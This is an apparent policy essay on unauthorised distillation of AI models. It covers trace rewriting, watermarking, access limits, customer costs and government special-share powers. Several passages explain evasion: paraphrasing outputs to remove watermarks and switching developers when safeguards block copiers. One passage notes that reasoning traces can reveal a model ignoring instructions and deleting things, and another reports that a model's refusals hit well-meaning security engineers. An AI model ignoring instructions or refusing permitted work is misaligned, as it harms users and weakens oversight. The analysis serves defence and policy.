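Rewriting a finished trace may do less harm. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes rewriting that keeps the useful information for human readers. The researchers observed that traces are full of self-talk, which conveys little reasoning but is hard for a student model to predict. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) got a strong effect just by instructing a language model to rewrite the traces, and the teacher's performance stayed the same or improved.

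These methods are hard to compare because researchers make different assumptions about the copier. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues separate the number of requests a copier can afford from the number of different questions it has. A copier with few questions and plenty of money can ask each one many times and keep the best replies. They also distinguish an API that only takes requests from one that lets the customer write the start of the model's answer. They found that changing such assumptions can change whether antidistillation sampling is judged to work. They also warn that researchers in related fields have often tested defences only against attackers who didn't adapt, and that later attackers broke those defences.

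### Marking outputs

A watermark doesn't stop anyone from copying a model, but it may help to prove that they did. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half at each position, and makes the model slightly favour green tokens. Readers don't notice. Someone with the key can count the green tokens, which should make up about half of any text that has no watermark. If *g* of *n* tokens are green, the surplus in standard deviations is

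*z* = (*g* − 0.5*n*) / (0.5√*n*)

If 600 of 1,000 tokens are green, *z* is 6.3, and the chance of ordinary text having at least that many green tokens is less than one in a billion.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues showed that a student can pick up this preference from the teacher's text. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the watermark with high confidence even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked. The preference is weaker in the student than in the teacher, so detecting it takes more text. If 52% of a student's tokens are green, 1,000 tokens give a *z* of 1.3, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 tokens, *z* is 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

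A copier can try to remove the mark by having another model paraphrase the answers before training on them. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) report in *Asking Back* that this can remove the mark without losing the knowledge. To make a mark that could survive paraphrasing, they put it in how the model interacts with a user instead of in its choice of words. For example, the model might habitually reply to certain requests with a question. Ma and colleagues put a mark in rewritten reasoning, and report that they could recognise student models trained on it with essentially no false alarms.

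Evidence like this would help with the weakest part of OpenAI's case against DeepSeek, the link between collecting outputs and training on them. It wouldn't establish who collected the outputs, since a student model could pick up a watermark from answers on public web pages or from another company's student model trained on marked text. A watermark in the reasoning would be better evidence than one in ordinary answers, because hidden reasoning seldom ends up on the web by accident.

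### Keeping the best models for approved customers

A developer can also sell its strongest model only to customers it has approved. So far, developers have done this mainly to prevent misuse. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would limit the release of GPT-6 Astra because of concerns about hacking. Anthropic restricts Mythos to approved organisations for similar reasons. These restrictions also limit copying, because a copier has to get approval or find an approved customer willing to help.

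A developer can also sell the model widely but block its most dangerous skills, since a copier can't collect answers that the model won't give. In one test of computer security, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Fortune notes that Astra may also refuse people with good intentions, such as an engineer who wants to find and fix a weakness in a program.

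### What honest customers pay

An error rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but customers increasingly use models through software that sends many requests for a single task. If a task takes 200 requests and each has a 0.1% chance of a wrongful block, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

Anthropic's rate of wrongful blocks is below 0.1%, but these blocks probably fall mostly on a few kinds of work, so most customers will see a lower rate and some a higher one. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that customers may have to pay for blocked requests. OpenAI has not published an error rate for its new defences.

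Some customers also have to rebuild their software. Programs that work on long tasks often shorten the conversation, for instance by summarizing old messages or trimming tool results. 日本時事新聞 explains that with OpenAI's newer models, this now discards the model's reasoning after the edited point. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the conversation without editing it, or to shorten it with OpenAI's own tool. Anthropic has also asked some developers to change how their software works.

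Hiding a model's reasoning also has a safety drawback. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them when a model works unattended. The trace isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that the model has stopped following instructions, and someone who sees it in time can step in before the model deletes something important. A summary may omit that sign. The developer can still read the full trace, but customers and independent researchers have to trust the developer to check it.

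The developer also loses revenue from the customers it turns away, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a figure for this. The alleged copiers probably weren't very valuable customers. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, the 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report would have cost about $19 million, and people using stolen cards or flat-price subscriptions would have paid less. Refusing every company in China must cost Anthropic far more, since most of them would only want to use Claude for their own work.

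### Why one developer's defences don't go far

A copier that one developer blocks can use another developer's model instead, as Zhipu's staff reportedly did when Fable's safeguards stopped them. The copy still competes with the first developer's products, so it may hurt that developer almost as much as if it had sold the answers itself.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a developer's choice. Suppose developers A and B sell equally good models. Copiers have $10 million and will spend it wherever they can. If they copy either model, each developer later loses $20 million of business. Strong defences cost a developer $4 million, mainly because they annoy honest customers. The table shows each developer's result in millions of dollars.

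| | B defends its model | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A defends its model | A: −4, B: −4 | A: −24, B: −10 |
| A doesn't | A: −10, B: −24 | A: −15, B: −15 |

A should do whatever it expects B to do. If B defends its model, A loses $4 million by defending its own and $10 million by leaving it open. If B leaves its model open, A will lose the $20 million either way, so it should save the cost of defences and take half of the copiers' money. The developers can therefore both end up with strong defences or both with weak ones, depending on what they expect of each other.

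If defences cost $12 million, each developer does better by staying open whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both defended their models. In practice, the cost of defences probably matters more to a leading developer than the copiers' payments, which are small by its standards. Javaheri and colleagues point out that customers tend to choose the better product over the better-defended one. The copiers' payments may matter a good deal to a reseller or a small developer short of money.

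The example also leaves out possible harm to third parties. If a copied model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital is harmed, but the developer has no commercial reason to take that harm into account.

With more developers, one that doesn't restrict access may be enough to supply every copier. The developers' models differ, so a copier that wants one model's strengths can't always get them elsewhere. But it may be able to substitute an open-weight model, which it can use without passing an account check. CNAS notes that several developers, including OpenAI, sell business customers distillation tools for training their own versions of the developers' models. So these developers can't simply block everyone who appears to be collecting training data.

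Developers have begun to work together on the problem. OpenAI shares signs of copying with its competitors, and its *Combatting adversarial distillation* advises them on defences. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI recommends checking for leaked reasoning in tool instructions as well as answers, retesting defences against old attacks whenever the defences change, and agreeing with business partners on when to close accounts. All this is voluntary, and a developer that expects its competitors to ignore the advice has less reason to follow it, unless a government legally requires all developers to have strong defences.

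## What a special share could say about access and release

Copying a model through its answers doesn't trigger a veto over sales, but a special share can cover more than sales. The one in U.S. Steel covers plant closures and the price of steel. A share in an AI developer could cover who gets access to its models and what it publishes. How much that would reduce copying depends on the kind of power the government gets.

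### Four tools

A government could ask for any of these:

- a consent right, which forbids the company to take a listed decision until the government agrees;
- a standing duty, which requires the company to keep doing something, such as checking who its customers are;
- a right to information and audit, which lets the government or an inspector see the company's records;
- a power of suspension, which lets the government order the company to stop something it is already doing.

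A consent right, which is a veto in the usual sense, can't stop fraud. It works because somebody in the company knows that a listed decision is coming and asks the government for consent before taking it. When a copier opens an account in the name of a dentist in Leeds, the developer thinks it is serving a dentist. It hasn't decided to serve the copier, so the government has no decision to block.

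The government could insist on approving every new account. If a developer gained a million accounts a month and an official spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take about 83,000 hours a month, or the full-time work of more than 500 people. The officials would also be checking the same false documents that had fooled the developer.

A standing duty can at least reach the developer's own carelessness. American judges sometimes define carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose cost *B* is less than the expected harm it would prevent:

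*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is its size. Suppose better account checks cost a developer $4 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious copying campaign from 30% to 10%. If a campaign costs the developer $15 million in lost business, the checks save it an average of $3 million a year, which is less than they cost, so it has no commercial reason to pay for them. If the campaign also does $35 million of harm to other people, the checks prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year, including the developer's own losses, and a developer that owed the public a duty of care would have to introduce them.

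A duty to keep copiers out can require only reasonable care, because a developer would have to close its service to guarantee that none get in. A developer that took reasonable care but was still deceived would not have breached the duty, even though the copier would keep the answers it had collected.

A right of audit would let the government check whether the developer is being careful. At present outsiders have little more than the totals that developers choose to publish. An auditor could take a sample of closed accounts, find out how long each stayed open after the first warning sign, and check the reasons for linking them to a particular company. The auditor might have to read some customers' conversations, which would reduce the privacy of customers who have done nothing wrong.

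A power to suspend access is useful because it can work quickly. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-linked operators in June averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, an order that took two days would come after about 1.3 million exchanges, and one that took a month would come after about 19 million. But a developer that finds someone copying its model will normally close the accounts itself, so the power matters mainly when the developer is reluctant to do so, perhaps because the accounts belong to a reseller that brings in a lot of money.

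A government that has the power to stop a company may still be unable to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). A minister who suspended a model that millions of people use at work would face similar pressure. An order to suspend a group of accounts or a single feature would be much easier to maintain.

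### Agreements that already govern conduct

U.S. Steel's charter, the American equivalent of articles of association, shows how detailed these powers can get. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the relevant article, which lists ten things the company may not do without written consent. Some are rare decisions, such as changing the company's name, but others affect ordinary business for years. Until June 2030, the company needs consent to cut employees' base salaries or to let its average spot price over any six months fall below 85% of a published index. While Donald Trump is president, consent must come from him or someone he designates. At other times, it comes from the Treasury and Commerce departments.

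The government can also monitor the company. A separate national security agreement sets up a committee of three independent directors who supervise compliance and report to both the board and the government (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). The government also appoints one director, and Trump gave that seat to a Commerce Department lawyer (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

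Less is known about enforcement. The charter voids any act taken without the required consent. When the deal closed, the Axios article *Japan's Nippon Steel completes its U.S. Steel takeover* (2025) said it was unclear what other enforcement mechanisms existed, and Fortune (2025) reported that the companies had not released the security agreement.

In the one known dispute, the government only had to threaten to use its share. AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025) reports that U.S. Steel had told workers at its Granite City plant that it would close in November 2025 but that they would still be paid. The commerce secretary warned the chief executive that the administration wouldn't allow it, and the company backed down on 19 September. The White House said in a statement carried by TTNews that it had threatened to invoke the share. The charter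 forbids closing or idling the plant before June 2027, except for temporary idling, so U.S. Steel might have had an argument to make in court, but a company that needs the government's goodwill may never make it.

Britain more often attaches conditions to a particular deal. A minister who has reviewed an acquisition under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* can allow it subject to a final order. Under section 26, an order can require people to do or not do particular things, and can appoint someone to supervise them. White & Case's *UK FDI* counts nine final orders in the year to March 2026, of which eight imposed conditions and one blocked a deal.

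Some of these conditions are close to what an AI developer might face. When a British maker of cable protection technology was acquired in May 2026, the minister required the parties to meet specific cyber security standards and to notify the government before transferring assets or intellectual property or entering certain collaborations, according to the UK government's *Acquisition of Balmoral Comtec Limited by Freudenberg Flow Technologies Limited* (2026). GovConExec's *UK Approves IonQ’s $1B Acquisition of Oxford Ionics With Security Conditions* reports that the American buyer of Oxford Ionics, which builds quantum computers, had to keep current and future hardware in Britain so that it could be independently assessed. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* describes orders that required security audits, or government approval before the company sold or licensed parts of a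 facility.

Breaking an order without a reasonable excuse is a crime. Mondaq puts the maximum civil fine at £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* also allows daily penalties of up to £200,000 or 0.1% of turnover. For a developer with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximums would be £1 billion and £20 million for each day it fails to comply.

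But a minister can make a final order only after a trigger event, or when one is in prospect, and only to deal with a risk arising from that event. If an investor bought 30% of a British developer and seemed likely to relax its account checks, the minister could require the developer to keep them. Copying that began before the purchase, and that the purchase did not make worse, would not justify an order.

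American agreements with foreign-owned companies deal more directly with access. If a foreign company owns an American defence contractor that does classified work, the Defense Department usually requires measures to keep classified information from the owner. BAE Systems' American subsidiary works under a special security agreement. American directors from outside the group outnumber the parent's representatives on the board, a technology control plan sets out who may see what, and the subsidiary monitors its communications with the parent. If the subsidiary breaks the agreement, the government can withdraw its security clearance and its classified contracts.

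A penalty against T-Mobile is the nearest thing to a precedent for a duty of care over access. T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is German, signed a national security agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. In 2024 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, announced that it had fined the company $60 million. The fine was for failing to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and failing to report some of the incidents promptly, so the committee didn't need to show that T-Mobile had chosen to give anyone the data.

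### Which decisions to reserve

A consent right suits a decision if everyone can tell when the company is about to make it, waiting for an answer does little damage, and a refusal would do little harm to honest people. Five decisions that affect copying differ a good deal in these respects.

Publishing a model's weights is the best candidate for requiring the government's consent. It gives away more than any number of answers, nobody can reverse it, and a developer usually plans it weeks ahead, so a month's wait is tolerable. The requirement should also cover handing the weights to a single outside company, except a cloud company that only hosts the model. It should cover capable student models too, because a developer could otherwise distil its best model and publish the copy. Since the requirement would burden researchers and small companies that rely on open-weight models, it should apply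 only to a developer's most capable ones.

Permission to train on outputs is easy to recognise when it is negotiated in a contract, but harder when a developer sells a standard distillation tool to thousands of businesses, most of them for narrow uses such as spam filtering. Exempting small quantities would be a mistake, since Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a model with only 1,000 examples. It would be better to require the government's consent only when the customer is building a general-purpose model or receiving full reasoning traces. Such contracts are few, and they take long enough to negotiate that waiting a few weeks for the government's reply would do little harm.

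Opening service to a restricted region is also a clear and infrequent decision, provided the government publishes a list of regions. A veto would guard against the company changing its policy, for example under new managers who wanted the revenue. It would not have stopped the campaigns of 2026, which allegedly relied on false names. The company would lose sales in the region, and the government might be tempted to add a country to the list during an unrelated trade dispute.

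OpenAI found in an experiment that showing customers full reasoning traces makes copying easier, but the decision to show them is poorly suited to a veto. A developer can turn the feature on in an afternoon for 1% of its users to see whether they like it. The line between a long summary and a full trace is also unclear, and customers and safety researchers have good reasons to want the traces. Requiring advance notice would let officials object to a plan to show full traces to all customers without having to approve every experiment. When someone extracts a trace by a trick, there is no decision for officials to veto, so only a standing duty could cover that case.

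A veto does the most harm when it covers the release of new models. Developers update their models constantly, and updates range from bug fixes to large jumps in ability. If a rival is four months behind, a 30-day wait uses up a quarter of the time the developer has the better product. The wait delays copying, but it also keeps the model from every honest customer. The American government can already review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, so an American special share should probably add no further power over releases.

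### An illustrative clause

The following clause for a company's articles is an invented example. "Covered Model" would need a definition based on tested ability, and "Listed Territory" would need a published list.

> 1. The Company must obtain the Government's written consent before it (a) publishes the weights of a Covered Model or gives them to anyone except a hosting provider; (b) lets anyone outside its group train a general-purpose model on a Covered Model's outputs; or (c) offers a Covered Model in a Listed Territory. If the Government does not reply within 20 working days, the Company may proceed.
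> 2. The Company must take reasonable steps to prevent people from gaining access to Covered Models by deception or using their outputs for training without authorisation.
> 3. The Company must report any suspected large-scale breach within three days and give an independent auditor the relevant records.
> 4. The Government may order the Company to suspend the accounts or feature involved for up to 14 days, and must give written reasons.

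An ordinary API customer can subscribe under this clause without anyone's consent, as it should be. If the customer later trains a competing model on answers it has saved, the clause does almost nothing, because it binds the developer, which has not permitted the training. The developer would have to sue for breach of contract.

When a copier uses fraudulent accounts, the duty, the reporting rule and the power of suspension apply, but the consent rights don't, because the developer has neither permitted the training nor offered its model in a Listed Territory. Suppose a developer faced a campaign like the one Anthropic described in June, with 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days. If the developer first suspected the campaign on day 10 and reported it on day 13, and the minister ordered a suspension on day 14, the copier would already have about 9 million exchanges. The order would prevent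 the other 20 million only if the copier couldn't open new accounts. If the developer closed the accounts on day 10 without waiting for the minister, the clause would have added only the report.

The clause works best on an open-weight release, where the developer has to ask and the minister can refuse. But the remedy in U.S. Steel's charter would be of little use if the developer published without asking. A court can treat an unauthorised merger as void, but ruling that a release was unauthorised wouldn't make thousands of people delete the file. The government would need to hear of the plan in time to get a court order, or have penalties heavy enough to deter the directors. The clause would also give the government no power over anyone else's open-weight models.

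### Objections

Critics can fairly say that a clause like this draws the state into a company's daily business. This has already happened at U.S. Steel. Fortune described the White House as willing to insert itself aggressively into a private company's affairs, and a floor under steel prices is only distantly connected to defence. At an AI company, "reasonable steps" could grow into official instructions on how to design the sign-up page. A short list of consent rights limits this danger, but the duty of care is harder to confine because what it requires changes as copiers change their methods.

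Abuse is a more serious worry. A minister who can refuse or delay approval can ask for something in return, such as a chatbot that is kinder to the government. U.S. Steel's charter makes this easier by naming one politician. It has a modest safeguard against private interests. S&P Global (2025) reports that nobody affiliated with Ancora, an investment company that had tried to replace U.S. Steel's management, may exercise the president's consent rights.

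Courts may not offer much protection. Companies have challenged two British final orders, and Forsters' *2:nil* reports that they lost both times and that the judges deferred to the government on what threatens national security. A deadline and written reasons, as in the illustrative clause, would make misuse easier to see but wouldn't prevent it.

Other critics object to government shareholdings in general. R Street argues that public ownership of important technology companies reliably leads to stagnation and cronyism. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that Norway's government has been slower to act on climate change because the country's wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies and the government depends on their profits. This is a good argument against giving the same government both a veto and 5% of the profits. It is much weaker against a special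 share alone, since the one in U.S. Steel pays no dividends.

A consent right over weights could also hold back research. Most of the academic distillation experiments described earlier, including those that tested defences, used open-weight models. Officials will tend to refuse consent if they would be blamed for a dangerous release but get no credit for a useful one. Letting the developer proceed if it gets no reply would reduce delay, but it would not stop officials from refusing too often.

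A special share binds only one company, and I find this objection the hardest to answer with better drafting. If that company must check its customers carefully and a competitor need not, copiers and some honest customers will move to the competitor. The government could take the same share in every leading developer. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes Altman's idea that each of them should hand over 5% of its stock, and a special share could come with it. But a start-up that became a leading developer a year later would not be covered until it signed, and by then the government would in effect be writing a general rule one company at a time.

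### A rule for every developer

A general rule could be a licence or a security standard. Under licensing, a developer would need a regulator's permission before selling access to any model above a certain level of ability, and could lose that permission. Under a security standard, it could sell access without permission but would have to meet published requirements, enforced by inspections and fines. Banks face both kinds of rule, whoever owns them. They need a licence to operate, and they must check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

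The main advantage of a general rule is that careful developers don't lose business to careless ones. Legislators also debate it in public, and a company can read it before deciding to enter the market. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty* (2026) makes a related case for sensible legislation over public ownership. Ownership would give officials strong oversight, but having a few experts decide technical questions without much transparency isn't the same as democratic control.

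A general rule also has drawbacks. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and a quarter of revenue for one that earns $20 million. Exempting less capable models would spare most small companies. Licensing would cause longer delays than a security standard and give a regulator much the same opportunity for favouritism as a special share gives a minister. Neither licensing nor a security standard would bind a developer abroad that doesn't sell in the country.

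A legislature also has to pass a general rule. The United States has so far left the companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, their executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Three weeks later, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the leading companies were building a national structure to govern themselves.

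A special share can be quicker to arrange than a statute if the company wants something from the government. Nippon Steel accepted one because it needed approval for its takeover. Without such leverage, the government has to persuade whoever controls the company. At Anthropic, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust appoints most of the directors, so both would probably have to agree. Wilkins and Tucker argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. For copying, the more practical benefit is that a special share's terms can fit one developer's models and contracts better than an industry-wide statute can.

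Customer checks, reporting, audits and suspensions belong in a general security standard, because copiers will go to whichever developer lacks them. A special share makes more sense for the few decisions that one company makes knowingly and can't undo, especially publishing the weights of its best model. Even then, a general rule would be better if several developers had models of similar ability, since stopping one from publishing would achieve little while the others were free to do so.
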